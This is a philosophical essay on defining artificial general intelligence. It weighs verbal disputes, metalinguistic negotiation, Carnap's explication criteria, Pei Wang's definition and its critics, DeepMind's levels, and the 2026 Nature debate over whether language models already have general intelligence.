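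In 2023 Microsoft researchers reported "sparks" of artificial general intelligence in GPT-4. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, describes the argument that followed as one between people who largely agreed about what the model did but not about whether it counted as general intelligence. That may be true of many of them, but they could still have been arguing about more than a word, because people who agree about a model's answers can disagree about how it produced them. Chalmers makes the related point that no sentence is verbal or factual by itself, so "Is Astra an AGI?" can be a verbal question for one pair of people and a factual one for another.

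Nadia and Tom might protest that even if they agree about AGI-1 and AGI-2, they still disagree about which one is *really* AGI. Chalmers replies that it's hard to see what could depend on the answer. If they want to know what most people mean by the term, they can do a survey. If they already know that and everything Astra can do, he thinks it would be "fetishistic" to value the further truth about which one is AGI. He allows that some words may be so basic that a disagreement involving them can't be stated without them, and "good" might be one. "AGI" isn't, because every definition of it so far has used other words.

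Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, gave similar advice in two 2008 essays, *Taboo Your Words* and *Replace the Symbol with the Substance*. He took the idea from a party game in which players describe a word without saying it or several related words. Chalmers's test requires only a replacement that both parties understand in the same way, but Yudkowsky also wants people to picture the thing itself, because a definition can be just another label. If Tom replaces "AGI" with "a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", he may still have no idea what he expects to happen. A more useful replacement would describe an accounts office after the system arrives, including who notices a duplicate invoice and who approves the payments. Tom could write this description even without Nadia there to disagree.

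### Arguing about how to use a word

Chalmers thinks words sometimes matter, so a dispute can be verbal and still be worth having. For example, a court has to decide what counts as murder, and people's attitudes to an act may depend on whether they call it torture.

Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, explain how people can disagree about what a word should mean. Two cooks, Oscar and Callie, taste the same chili. Oscar says it's spicy and Callie says it isn't. They agree about how it tastes, and each says something true by their own standard of spiciness. But each is also recommending a standard, and they can't adopt both. The choice matters because cooks tend to stop adding spice once everyone in the kitchen calls the chili spicy.

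Oscar and Callie disagree about how people ought to use a word. Plunkett and Sundell call this a "metalinguistic negotiation", to distinguish it from a disagreement about how people already use the word. If a visitor asks what counts as tall around here, a local can point to someone and say "He's tall". If another local disagrees, the two can settle the matter by looking into the local custom. Oscar and Callie can't settle their dispute this way, because they have no agreed custom to look up.

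People who argue over a definition may be trying to persuade their audience rather than each other. *Varieties of Metalinguistic Negotiation* (Plunkett and Sundell, 2023) discusses an argument on sports radio about whether the racehorse Secretariat was one of the greatest athletes of the twentieth century. One speaker thought that a horse could be an athlete and the other didn't. Neither was likely to give in, but thousands of listeners might change how they thought about horses, or about human excellence. The argument between Huang and Marcus looks similar. Marcus probably didn't expect Huang to withdraw his claim that "AGI has arrived", but investors and journalists were reading.

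More depends on the definition of "AGI" than on that of "athlete". Aguilera Briones argues that whoever defines AGI also decides when a company can say it has arrived, and that this can change the company's valuation and trigger or delay regulation. The reported Microsoft agreement is an especially clear example because it makes the word part of a contract. Nadia and Tom could agree on every fact about Astra and still have a good reason to argue about whether a law that mentions AGI should apply to it.

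This also explains why people fight over the old word instead of inventing a new one. If all that mattered was having a label for a set of abilities, "raimex" would do. In 1938 the philosopher Charles Stevenson described what he called persuasive definitions, in which a speaker tries to change what a word applies to while keeping the approval or disapproval that comes with it. Subasioglu and Subasioglu openly do something like this. They call their proposal "True Intelligence" and admit that the name implies that other systems aren't truly intelligent. They considered more neutral names but kept this one because the contrast with mere mimicry was the point of their argument. They add that the architectural conditions in their definition are neutral, since anyone can check whether a system meets them without approving of the system. That seems right, so a critic can accept the conditions and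 reject the name.

Some philosophers think that Plunkett and Sundell classify too many disputes as negotiations over how to use a word. Marques, in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, argues that such a negotiation is neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. *Spicy, tall, and metalinguistic negotiations* objects that the account implies that competent speakers don't know what they are saying, since most people who argue about whether a chili is spicy think they are talking about the chili, not the word "spicy". According to this paper, speakers can convey a recommendation about a word only if they know that they mean different things by it. Plunkett and Sundell accept that people may not realize they are negotiating over a word, and may even angrily deny it, but they think this is no stranger than being wrong about one's own motives.

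The objection is weaker for AGI than for chili, because people who argue about AGI often discuss the word openly, as Marcus did in his reply to Huang. But it's a good warning against treating every argument about AGI as an argument about the word. Someone who says "Astra isn't an AGI" may simply think it can't do what other people say it can.

### Contested concepts and bad definitions

In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie described a class of concepts, such as art and democracy, that competent people will go on disputing however much evidence they collect. He called these concepts essentially contested. If "general intelligence" is one of them, no future model will settle what AGI means. Aguilera Briones finds that it has several of the features Gallie listed:

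- It is appraisive, which means that people who apply it are usually giving credit as well as describing something.
- It is internally complex. Learning, reasoning, memory and breadth all seem to be part of it, and people can give them different weights.
- It is open to revision when new cases turn up, as when people dropped physical skills from their definitions of AGI.
- The rival users know that others apply it differently, and they use this in their own favour.

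Gallie also required the rivals to recognise a shared exemplar, an original case that they all accept as genuine. Aguilera Briones leaves open whether general intelligence has one. The human mind is the obvious candidate, since most people who use the term would apply it to humans, but Legg and Hutter's definition doesn't mention people, so it's doubtful that everyone starts from this example. Gallie's last condition is that the competition should plausibly help sustain or develop what the exemplar achieved. This makes sense for art, because painters who disagree about what art is may all produce good work. It's harder to see how human minds would benefit from an argument about whether Astra is an AGI.

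General intelligence therefore fits Gallie's description only in part. From this, Aguilera Briones concludes only that better test results won't be enough to end the disagreement. Something else might, such as a vote. Astronomers voted in 2006 to settle their official definition of "planet", which excludes Pluto, but a vote would be harder to arrange for a word that companies use to describe their own products.

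Some definitions of a contested concept are better than others, and we can reject a bad one without agreeing on the best. People have argued for centuries about what democracy is, but "rule by a hereditary monarch" is a bad definition of it. Aguilera Briones proposes scoring definitions of AGI on five criteria for use as a public standard, and asking who wrote each one and who stands to gain from it. The author did all the scoring, so we don't yet know whether other people would reach similar results. Anyone who disputes a score must still give a reason, and that reason can be good or bad.

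People can also argue about whether the reasons for a stipulation are true. For example, Subasioglu and Subasioglu call their definition of True Intelligence a stipulation and say they offer it partly because it is "assessable". They give criteria for assessing five of its six components, but admit that they have no independent measure of the sixth, Interconnectedness. A critic can therefore object that the definition is only partly assessable, without claiming to know what intelligence really is.

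## Which criteria should a definition of AGI meet?

Subasioglu and Subasioglu wanted a definition that people could assess. Other authors want one that is short, close to ordinary speech, or helpful to engineers, and these aims often conflict. The best-known list of criteria for such a definition comes from Rudolf Carnap's *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). Before proposing an exact meaning for "probability", Carnap asked what would make one exact meaning better than another.

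### Carnap's method

Explication replaces a concept that people already use, but that is too vague for science, with a more exact one. Carnap called the old concept the explicandum and the new one the explicatum. Because the old concept is vague, nobody can prove that the new one is right. People can only ask whether it is a satisfactory replacement.

One of his examples is the word "warm", which sorts things into two groups with no clear line between them. Someone who has just come in from the snow will draw the line in a different place from someone who has just left a sauna. "Warmer" is better because it puts things in order. Temperature is better still because it gives each thing a number. People who disagree about whether a room is warm can then agree that it is 19 degrees, and physicists can state how the volume of a gas changes with temperature.

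Another example is "fish". In everyday speech the word once covered almost any animal that lives in water, including whales. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower class of cold-blooded animals with gills. They did so because they had found that the animals in the narrower class have far more in common, not because they had discovered that sailors were wrong about what "fish" meant. A biologist who learns that an animal belongs to the narrower class can therefore infer a lot about its anatomy.

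Carnap had four requirements for a replacement, which Pei Wang quotes in full in *Working Definition*, a page of A General Theory of Intelligence:

- Similarity. People can use the new concept in most of the cases where they have used the old one, though considerable differences are acceptable.
- Exactness. The rules for using the new concept are exact enough to connect it with other scientific concepts.
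- Fruitfulness. The new concept helps people to state many general truths, such as empirical laws.
- Simplicity. The new concept is as simple as the other three requirements permit.

Carnap asked only that a concept meet these requirements "to a sufficient degree", and he ranked simplicity last. Temperature is a more complicated concept than warmth, but physicists would not go back to "warm" for that reason. Some philosophers object that a replacement very different from the original concept merely changes the subject.

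Carnap also wanted people to say informally which use of the old word they were replacing. This is a large part of defining AGI, because the term has been used in different ways. Gubrud meant machines that could take over industrial and military operations, while many people now mean a system that can do whatever a person does at a computer. Someone who defines the second idea precisely isn't trying to define the first, so failing to match Gubrud's use isn't a flaw in their definition.

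### Wang's version of the list

Wang's *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019) is the fullest attempt to justify a definition of intelligence by this method. Wang distinguishes a dictionary (lexical) definition from a working definition, which prescribes how a research project will use the term. He thinks the dictionary definition of AI is easy to give, since it is whatever AI researchers have been doing. That is good enough for a conference reviewer deciding whether a paper is on topic, but it would be a chaotic goal for a project because AI researchers have been doing so many different things. He also thinks that researchers who refuse to define AI still commit themselves to a definition through their choice of goals and tests.

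Under Wang's reading of similarity, an ordinary person must be able to meet the definition, or it would be about something other than intelligence. The definition also shouldn't be restricted to people, because that would rule out intelligent animals and machines in advance. But it shouldn't cover everything, since most people don't think a program that sorts a list is intelligent. Wang is willing to ignore some uses of the word, such as advertisers calling a product "intelligent" because it improves on last year's.

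Wang uses "exactness" to mean a clear boundary, ideally a condition that is both necessary and sufficient. Defining intelligence as "thinking" or "having a mind" isn't wrong, but it leaves the boundary as blurred as before. Wang believes intelligence comes in degrees, so the definition should also help people determine how intelligent a system is. He prefers formal definitions but doesn't think formality is enough. Mathematicians have fully specified probability with a few axioms, but people still argue about what a probability is when they apply it to the world.

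Wang changes the criterion of fruitfulness the most. Carnap wanted concepts that appear in many laws, as temperature does. Wang wants a definition that gives researchers a clear goal, helps them decide which features of the human mind to copy and which to leave out, makes some old problems solvable, and distinguishes AI's subject matter from that of computer science or psychology. A definition could do well on one version and badly on the other. "A machine that can fold any shirt in ten seconds" would give engineers a clear goal, but it's hard to imagine many scientific laws about such machines. Wang's version makes sense for something that nobody has built yet, but it also favours authors who, like Wang, already have a design in mind.

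He values simplicity because simple concepts are easier to use. He doesn't claim that they are more likely to be true.

### Five ways for a machine to resemble a mind

Wang treats every working definition of AI as a choice about how a computer should resemble a person. He describes both the computer and the person by three sequences: what each perceives (P), its internal states (S) and its actions (A). He sorts the definitions into five families.

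- Structure: P, S and A are all similar. The computer goes through the same changes as a brain.
- Behaviour: P and A are similar, whatever happens inside. The Turing test belongs here.
- Capability: at some moments the computer gives a similar solution to a similar problem.
- Function: the computer turns problems into solutions in a similar way for some mental function, such as planning or learning. In symbols, a = f(p), where f is similar in both.
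- Principle: the computer's whole history of actions depends on its whole history of experience in a similar way. In symbols, A = F(P), where F is similar in both.

Wang thinks the first two families stay too close to human beings. Flying and flying like a bird are both reasonable engineering goals, but anyone who confuses them will reject many good aircraft for not flying like birds. Defining intelligence by behaviour has the same fault, because human behaviour depends on body and culture as well as intellect, so a brilliant extraterrestrial would probably fail the Turing test. Turing said that passing his test was enough to show thinking, but that a thinking machine might fail it.

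The capability family matters most for AGI, since OpenAI's charter, METR's definition and Google DeepMind's levels all belong to it. Wang first asks which problems require intelligence. Nilsson's employment test uses jobs, which have obvious practical value, but it is unclear why jobs should require intelligence when other problems don't. If every problem counts, AI is just another name for computing. If only problems that computers can't yet solve count, a problem stops counting as soon as a computer solves it.

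This difficulty is serious for a definition of intelligence, but much less so for a definition of AGI. Someone who defines AGI as a machine that can do most paid jobs doesn't have to explain why bookkeeping requires intelligence and long division doesn't. The definition is about breadth, and the list of jobs stays the same after a machine has learned to do them.

Wang's other objection to defining intelligence by capability is harder for AGI researchers to avoid. People don't usually call a problem-solving method intelligent if it just tries every possibility, even when the answer is perfect. The "Kludge AI" that MIRI imagined, a collection of narrow programs, might do most jobs without working anything out for itself. Anyone who thinks such a machine wouldn't be an AGI needs a definition that requires more than capability.

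Wang objects that the function family has split AI into specialisms whose results don't fit together. But he admits that the usual account of machine learning, in which one algorithm produces another from data, is exact, simple and fruitful in many domains, and objects only that it is less like human learning than he wants.

His own definition belongs to the principle family, and he also reports the standard criticism of that family, that intelligence is too messy for a neat theory. He expects most people to remain unconvinced until a system built on such a principle is widely recognised as intelligent.

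### Adaptation with too little knowledge and time

Wang defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". An ordinary program needs a well-defined problem, an algorithm that solves it, and enough time and memory to run it. People often have none of these and do reasonably well anyway, and Wang thinks that this is what intelligence is. For example, if a woman's car breaks down on a country road an hour before a job interview, she has no procedure for the situation, can't consider every option, and has no use for a perfect plan that takes two hours to work out.

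The second half of the definition describes the conditions under which the system works. The system must be finite, so it has to manage its memory and processing power. It must work in real time, so new tasks can turn up at any moment and each has a deadline. It must also be open, meaning that nobody restricts in advance what it may have to deal with. Wang chose "insufficient" over "limited" because limited resources can still be enough. A pocket calculator, for example, has very little memory but enough for sums.

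Adaptation means using past experience to cope with new situations. Wang restricts it to changes within the lifetime of one system, so evolving thicker fur doesn't make a species intelligent. He also counts the attempt rather than the result, since a system may adapt sensibly and still do worse than before if the future differs from the past. He considers a fixed ability, however impressive, the opposite of intelligence, and Chollet's measure likewise doesn't count existing skill.

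Wang can offer some support for the definition under each of Carnap's criteria. It covers people and animals but excludes ordinary software, which fits common usage fairly well, and it resembles what some psychologists say about human intelligence. Wang explains its main terms and derives many features of the mind from one idea. The definition has also guided the development of NARS (Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System), a program that revises its beliefs as evidence comes in and divides its time among competing tasks. NARS may approach the same task differently the second time because its experience has changed. Wang says that attention and forgetting both result from how NARS divides its resources and don't have to be programmed separately.

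NARS is good evidence that Wang's definition can guide a design. Whether that design leads to intelligence is a separate question. Wang doesn't claim that NARS is the only way to implement his definition.

One of his arguments relies too much on the definition. He argues that if intelligence is a set of principles, and people understand those principles well enough to program them, then a machine that follows them may outdo people at some problems but will remain comprehensible. He concludes that his approach leaves no room for "superintelligence" in the sense of an intellect beyond human understanding. The definition can determine whether a machine is called a "superintelligence", but whether people could follow what the machine was doing is a factual question. People can learn the rules of chess in an afternoon, but very few can explain why a strong chess program made a particular move.

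### What the commentators said

In 2020 the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* published commentaries on Wang's paper. Some test his definition against his own criteria, with mixed results.

In *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI*, Stone (2020) says that Wang's definition fails on exactness. "Adapt to its environment" doesn't obviously imply anything about beliefs or tasks, and readers need the two and a half pages of explanation that follow to learn what "insufficient knowledge and resources" means. The fault may lie in the one-line summary, since Wang's paper contains the explanation. But if the explanation is part of the definition, the definition is two and a half pages long and does less well on simplicity.

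Even the long version leaves some cases open. Suppose a chatbot works out how a company's filing system is organised during a long conversation, uses this to find a missing contract, and keeps nothing when the conversation ends. It adapted during its lifetime if the system is the chatbot within that conversation, but perhaps not if the system is the underlying model, which is unchanged afterwards. Wang also says that one system can be more intelligent than another by acquiring knowledge in more forms, reorganising it in more complicated ways or adapting more efficiently. He doesn't say what to conclude when one system is ahead in the first way and behind in the third.

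In *Discretionarily Constrained Adaptation Under Insufficient Knowledge & Resources*, Thórisson (2020), the most enthusiastic commentator, calls Wang's definition the most important one so far, but even he wants to make it longer. He compares a working definition to a searchlight, which should pick out the key aspects of something researchers don't yet understand, and argues that a long one is often better for complicated subjects. His example is a psychologist who defines cognitive development as the difference in a person's abilities between two points in time. This short definition would encourage researchers to compare test scores instead of studying how a mind grows. If Thórisson is right, simplicity should count for very little in the early years of a field, and Carnap was right to rank it last.

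Thórisson adds the phrase "discretionarily constrained", meaning that the system or someone else can put arbitrary conditions on how it adapts, such as doing the dishes without breaking any, or before noon. He wants this to distinguish thought from evolution, which can't take instructions. Wang had already excluded evolution in his explanation, though not in the definition itself, so Thórisson's proposal is partly a repair of the fault Stone noticed.

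Crosby and Shevlin (2020), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, think Wang's definition scores well on all four requirements but leaves out two kinds of intelligent system. They call the first the Resilient Expert. A bee navigates by landmarks, the position of the sun, the polarisation of light on cloudy days and tracking its own movements, so it rarely lacks what it needs to find its way. Wang could answer that navigation is only one task, and that his assumption concerns a system's overall situation. Crosby and Shevlin anticipate this reply and ask readers to imagine an expert with plenty of knowledge and resources in every domain. Wang's definition implies that this expert has no intelligence, only something like instinct. He could accept that, but most people would find it strange, so the definition would score lower on similarity.

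Their second case, the Fragile Genius, is a composer who writes brilliant symphonies but can't reliably feed or dress himself. This is less of a problem for Wang. There is no algorithm for a great symphony, so a composer who learns from earlier work and finishes a new one is already coping with insufficient knowledge. His trouble feeding and dressing himself shows that he adapts well in one area and badly in another. Crosby and Shevlin conclude from the two cases that success at difficult tasks should play a slightly larger part in the definition, though the bee supports this better than the composer does.

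Rapaport (2020), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, denies that Wang has defined AI. Wang defines only intelligence, and Rapaport regards even that definition as a theory of what intelligence is. This matters for the method because a theory can be false however fruitful and simple it is. But Wang uses the same definition both as a stipulation, to say what NARS is for, and as a theory, when he says that adaptation explains why people forget. Psychologists could test that explanation, and its failure would be a reason to think the definition less fruitful.

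Rapaport proposes defining AI as computational cognition, the branch of computer science that studies how much of cognition computers can carry out. He explains "cognition" with a list that includes belief, consciousness, emotion, learning and planning. Wang rejects definitions of this kind because the words on the list are just as vague as "intelligence". Rapaport answers that making them precise is part of the work of AI. Wang wants exactness at the start of the research, while Rapaport expects it at the end. The history of "fish" supports Rapaport, because zoologists could hardly have defined the narrower class before they had studied the anatomy of many animals. But a project that has to choose a design this year can't wait until the end of the research for an exact definition.

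Sutton (2020), in *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence*, prefers the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition, "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". Sutton says that a system has a goal if people understand it better by its outcomes than by its mechanism. A homeowner does best to think of a thermostat as trying to keep the room at 20 degrees, while the engineer repairing it thinks about switches and wires. Whether the thermostat has a goal therefore depends on who is looking at it. Sutton's definition is simple, but this is a serious drawback by Wang's standard of exactness, because a boundary that depends on the observer won't settle many disputes. Sutton's account of goals may still accurately describe how people use the word.

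Stone also objects to choosing a single definition of AI. He accepts Wang's as "a" definition but not "the" definition, because he thinks the field benefits when people work from different ones. Wang partly agrees. He writes that no working definition is the correct one and that he doesn't expect a consensus soon, but also that some definitions are better than others.

### How the weights decide the winner

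Wang admits that the four requirements conflict and that a researcher must compromise, in effect by taking a weighted sum of a definition's scores on each requirement. He says the weights are subjective. His comparison with the definition in *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) shows how much the choice of definition depends on them.

Legg and Hutter took informal definitions of human intelligence from experts, extracted the features they thought essential, and turned these into a mathematical measure that applies to any machine. This is explication, though they don't call it that. Their measure defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, with no limit on computing power. Wang admires the definition's exactness and simplicity but sees problems with its similarity and fruitfulness. Both sides appeal to ordinary usage to argue about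 whether the definition should limit resources. Wang points out that every intelligence test has a time limit, while Legg and Hutter say that people don't normally judge intelligence relative to the resources something uses.

The scores below, out of 5, are invented, but they roughly follow Wang's opinion of Legg and Hutter, and Stone's opinion of Wang. The last two columns give the weights that two imaginary researchers might choose.

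| Requirement | Legg and Hutter | Wang | Builder's weights | Theorist's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 2 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Exactness | 5 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Fruitfulness | 3 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Simplicity | 4 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The builder wants a machine that works under realistic conditions and that people would recognise as intelligent. For her, Legg and Hutter's definition scores (0.4 × 2) + (0.1 × 5) + (0.4 × 3) + (0.1 × 4) = 2.9, and Wang's scores 3.7. The theorist wants to prove theorems. For him, Legg and Hutter's definition scores 4.1 and Wang's scores 2.8. They agree on every score in the table but choose different definitions because they weight the requirements differently. If the two requirements in each pair have equal weight, as they do here, Legg and Hutter's definition scores higher than Wang's when exactness and simplicity together get more than 3/7 (about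 43 per cent) of the weight.

One definition is better than another under every weighting of the requirements only if it does at least as well on each requirement and better on at least one. Wang doesn't show this for his own definition. He admires the exactness of Legg and Hutter's, a quality Stone found lacking in Wang's. His objections to the five families at most favour the principle family, which also includes Legg and Hutter's definition. His conclusion that some working definitions are better than others still holds. But the claim in his abstract that his definition "sets a sound foundation for the field" holds only for people who weight the requirements roughly as the builder does.

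Adding up weighted scores also lets a definition make up for complete failure on one requirement by excelling at another, a fault Wang doesn't mention. Suppose "An AGI is a program that never loses at noughts and crosses" scores 5 for exactness, 5 for simplicity and 0 for the rest. Under the theorist's weights its total is 4.0, well above that of Wang's definition. Nobody would accept this result. Carnap's phrase "to a sufficient degree" suggests the obvious remedy, a minimum score for each requirement. A minimum of 2 would exclude the noughts and crosses definition but keep the two serious ones.

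Carnap's ranking of simplicity suggests another rule, which is to use it only to break ties. If the other three requirements count equally, the two definitions tie at 10 points, and Legg and Hutter's wins on simplicity. But if a reader studied Wang's two and a half pages and raised his exactness score from 2 to 3, Wang's would win. With scores this close, someone who already has a favourite can easily find plausible numbers to support it.

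The choice of weights still isn't arbitrary, because the builder can explain why she needs a definition that takes account of deadlines, and someone can challenge her explanation. But she can't use the total to prove the theorist wrong, because his purpose is different.

### A rival list from Google DeepMind

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind took a different approach in *Levels of AGI* (2023). They looked at nine earlier definitions or accounts of AGI, including the Turing test, the coffee test and OpenAI's charter, and drew six principles from their strengths and weaknesses:

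1. Count what a system can do, not how it does it. A definition shouldn't require humanlike thought or consciousness.
2. Count both generality and performance.
3. Require cognitive and metacognitive abilities, such as learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, but not a body.
4. Count what a system could do, even if nobody has put it to work.
5. Test it on realistic tasks that people value.
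6. Define stages on the way to AGI, not just one finishing line.

The levels follow from the second and sixth principles. The lowest is "emerging" and the highest is "superhuman". Between them, a "competent" AGI reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, an "expert" one the 90th and a "virtuoso" one the 99th. In 2023 Morris and colleagues placed ChatGPT at the emerging level. Carnap recommended replacing the yes-or-no question of whether something is warm with a scale. The levels do the same for AGI, but they only rank systems, and nobody has found laws about them like the laws about temperature.

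Some of the principles add to Carnap's list, and the fourth is especially useful. If a government banned machines from practising medicine, the machines would be no worse at diagnosis. A definition that required them to replace doctors would confuse what the technology can do with what the law allows and what patients like. Carnap's requirements are too general to rule out this mistake, since a definition based on jobs actually replaced could be quite exact and simple.

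But several of the six principles are part of a definition of AGI rather than criteria for judging one. Carnap's requirements apply to "probability" or "fish" as easily as to "AGI", while the first and third principles specify what counts as AGI. Wang deliberately breaks the first principle, because he defines intelligence as a way of solving problems and would count a genuine attempt to adapt even if it failed. Rejecting his definition for that reason would assume what he disputes. Morris and colleagues defend the principle by arguing that people can observe what a system does far more easily than whether it understands or is conscious. This argument appeals to exactness, so it still relies on one of Carnap's requirements.

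The six principles include neither simplicity nor a separate requirement of exactness. The lack of an exactness requirement matters more because the levels come without a list of tasks. Two laboratories could therefore follow all the principles, choose different tasks, and put the same model at different levels.

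## How closely must a definition follow what people already mean?

When Goertzel needed a name for his book, he considered "strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil already used for much the same thing. He rejected it partly because philosophers used the phrase for a thesis, named by John Searle, about whether a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. Goertzel could have stipulated a new sense, but some readers would have thought he was writing about Searle's thesis.

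The most obvious reason to stay close to existing usage is to avoid confusion. Another is that people have made forecasts and issued warnings about AGI for more than twenty years, and these may not apply if the term is given a new meaning. Wang's similarity requirement, like Carnap's, addresses these concerns but doesn't specify how much similarity is enough.

### Changing the subject

In 1963 the philosopher P. F. Strawson objected to Carnap's whole method, arguing that a scientific replacement for an ordinary concept does nothing to help someone who is puzzled by the original. He compared it to handing a physiology textbook to a man who sighs that he wishes he understood the human heart. Someone who wonders whether a machine could be as intelligent as she is, and learns that it scores 57 per cent on a set of tests, might likewise feel that her question hasn't been answered.

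Carnap replied that ordinary language is like a pocketknife, useful for many jobs, but that some jobs need a specialised tool. That's true, but it doesn't quite answer Strawson's objection that an exact concept doesn't solve problems about the ordinary one. Patrick Maher agreed in *Explication Defended* (2007) that Carnap's reply was inadequate, but argued that an exact concept can still help with the original problem. For example, a parent who asks whether a room is warm enough for a baby can use a thermometer to find out.

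Herman Cappelen argues in *Fixing Language* (2018) that a word's meaning can change without changing the topic, because topics are coarser than meanings. When a country lets same-sex couples marry, the word "marriage" comes to cover more couples, but people before and after the reform are still talking about marriage. Cappelen offers no formula for how much a meaning can change before the topic does. Other philosophers who want to improve concepts, such as Sally Haslanger, pay more attention to what people use a concept for.

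If purpose matters, the same definition can keep to the subject for one person and change it for another. Suppose someone defines AGI as a machine that can talk and reason about as broadly as an ordinary adult. This definition keeps to the subject for a philosopher who wants to know whether machines can have minds as broad as ours. It changes the subject for a reader who has long worried that AGI will overpower humanity, because a machine could meet the definition without being able to do that.

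### The exchange in *Nature*

In early February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in a *Nature* comment that current language models already have human-level general intelligence. They started from what they called a common informal definition, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. But as a reader's comment on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) points out, they didn't want to stipulate a definition. They preferred to work from cases such as people, who clearly have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which clearly lack it even though they are superhuman at sums. According to the passages quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they thought any exact threshold between such cases would be arbitrary.

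Chen and his colleagues were therefore making a claim about a concept that people already have. The objection "that isn't what the term means" may be wrong, but it is relevant to their claim, whereas it would be irrelevant to a pure stipulation.

They first listed what general intelligence doesn't require. It needn't be perfect, cover every subject, work like a human brain or exceed human ability. Johnson, in the university's account of the article, describes three tiers of evidence:

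- Turing-test level, which means basic literacy and adequate conversation. Another group at the university had found that judges took the model GPT-4.5 for a human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they did the actual humans.
- Expert level, which includes gold-medal results at olympiads and PhD-level problems in several fields.
- Superhuman level, which means revolutionary discoveries of a kind that few people ever make.

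They said that the best models had reached the first two. They thought fairness required us to credit the models with general intelligence, since we credit other people with it on much weaker evidence and without looking inside their heads.

Some philosophers attacked the definition using the same method as Chen and his colleagues. Tim Maudlin, commenting on Daily Nous, imagined a look-up table large enough to contain a good reply to anything anyone could type. It could do every task that a person does through a keyboard, but nobody would call it intelligent. Chen and his colleagues can't dismiss this example as unrealistic, because their own include aliens and oracles. It's a strong objection to defining intelligence by tasks alone, though language models are not look-up tables and may still be intelligent.

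Daniel Story noticed a different problem in the same discussion. The authors define general intelligence by what humans can do, but when critics point out that some of those tasks need a body, the authors accuse them of anthropocentric bias. They could reply that tasks needing a body aren't cognitive, but then they would have to say which tasks are.

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the longer version of a reply published in *Nature*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that the term has been redefined. They say it originally meant robust, flexible competence across a wide range of environments and tasks, including new ones, and that success on a fixed set of tests was never enough. They cite Legg and Hutter's 2007 definition and Goertzel's 2014 survey, and claim that this understanding stayed broadly stable for years until people began to weaken it, often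 when they had commercial reasons to.

Their weakest evidence that current systems fall short is economic. They cite a forecast that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years, but that depends on how companies use AI as well as on what AI can do. They also cite studies of workplace tasks from 2023, which are too old to be of much use in judging models released in 2026. The medical tests are more relevant because they examine the ability said to be missing. Models kept giving correct answers when key information was absent, which suggests that they weren't using it, and became unstable when researchers changed the questions slightly.

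In another experiment, people and models rated the reliability of news sources under the same conditions. Their final ratings often agreed, but people tended to hold back when the evidence was thin, while models gave confident answers. Quattrociocchi and colleagues conclude that similar answers can come from very different processes, which is true, but a different process isn't necessarily worse. The models' overconfidence is a better reason for doubt, since a system that can't tell when it lacks evidence will be unreliable on new problems. But Astra has since done well on the unfamiliar puzzles of ARC-AGI-3, which is at least some evidence of the flexibility Quattrociocchi and colleagues were looking for.

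### What the early writers meant

The best support for the historical claim is *Essentials of general intelligence* (Voss, 2002), a chapter written for Goertzel's book when it was still called *Real AI*. It described general intelligence as "the ability to learn anything". Voss thought a system's general intelligence should be judged by its ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills, not by how much it already had. He also criticised systems that learn everything in one batch and can't adjust afterwards without retraining. Language models still get most of their knowledge this way, although they can pick up new things within a conversation.

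But Voss aimed for roughly animal-level ability and left language and abstract thought for later. He placed dogs on the same continuum of generality as people. By his standard, an artificial dog that kept learning might be closer to AGI than a chatbot with an olympiad medal. He therefore asked for more than Chen and his colleagues in one respect and much less in most others.

Legg and Hutter's definition only partly supports Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus. It rewards success across many environments, which a list of exams can't capture. But it scores an agent only by how well it performs, regardless of how it does so, and Quattrociocchi and colleagues object at length to definitions based on behaviour.

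Goertzel's (2014) survey in *Artificial General Intelligence* is more awkward still. Its abstract reviews several approaches to defining AGI and suggests that tests for human-level AGI may be relatively straightforward. One of its examples is the Turing test, which the reply in *Nature* dismisses as easy to game. The other is a robot that can graduate from elementary school or university, which no chatbot has done. The reply also cites the 2025 definition by Hendrycks and colleagues as a reaffirmation of the old standard, but Marcus helped write it, so it isn't independent evidence of what other people meant.

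The historical claim is about half right. Learning and coping with novelty were central for several early writers, and a definition that counts only exam results leaves out both. But there was no single agreed standard to abandon. Gubrud, Voss, and Legg and Hutter would have disagreed about which machines qualified. Marcus takes a different view in *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, where he says that the definition has been reasonably clear for a long time, and that he based his own on conversations with Goertzel and Legg.

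The other side's appeal to history has gaps too. Chen and his colleagues say that the machines Turing envisioned have arrived, and that he would have assumed humans have general intelligence. In the Daily Nous discussion, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran doubts that Turing would have assumed this, noting that his 1950 paper asks whether machines can think and barely uses the word "intelligence" after the title.

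*Turing cycles* (2026) objects that Chen and his colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI". People adopted "AGI" to name something beyond ordinary AI, and the term still makes them think of C-3PO from *Star Wars* or Commander Data from *Star Trek*. A reader could accept every argument that language models have general intelligence and still feel misled by a headline saying that AGI is here.

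Existing usage may also not settle whether a word applies. A commenter on Leiter Reports imagines aliens whose favourite pastime is staring at a rock. Some people say that this isn't a game, because it involves no choices, and others say that it is, because the aliens do it for fun. The word "game" had worked well enough before this case arose. If language models are a similar case, historians could collect every use of "AGI" since 1997 and still not know whether the term applies to them.

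### Must most humans qualify?

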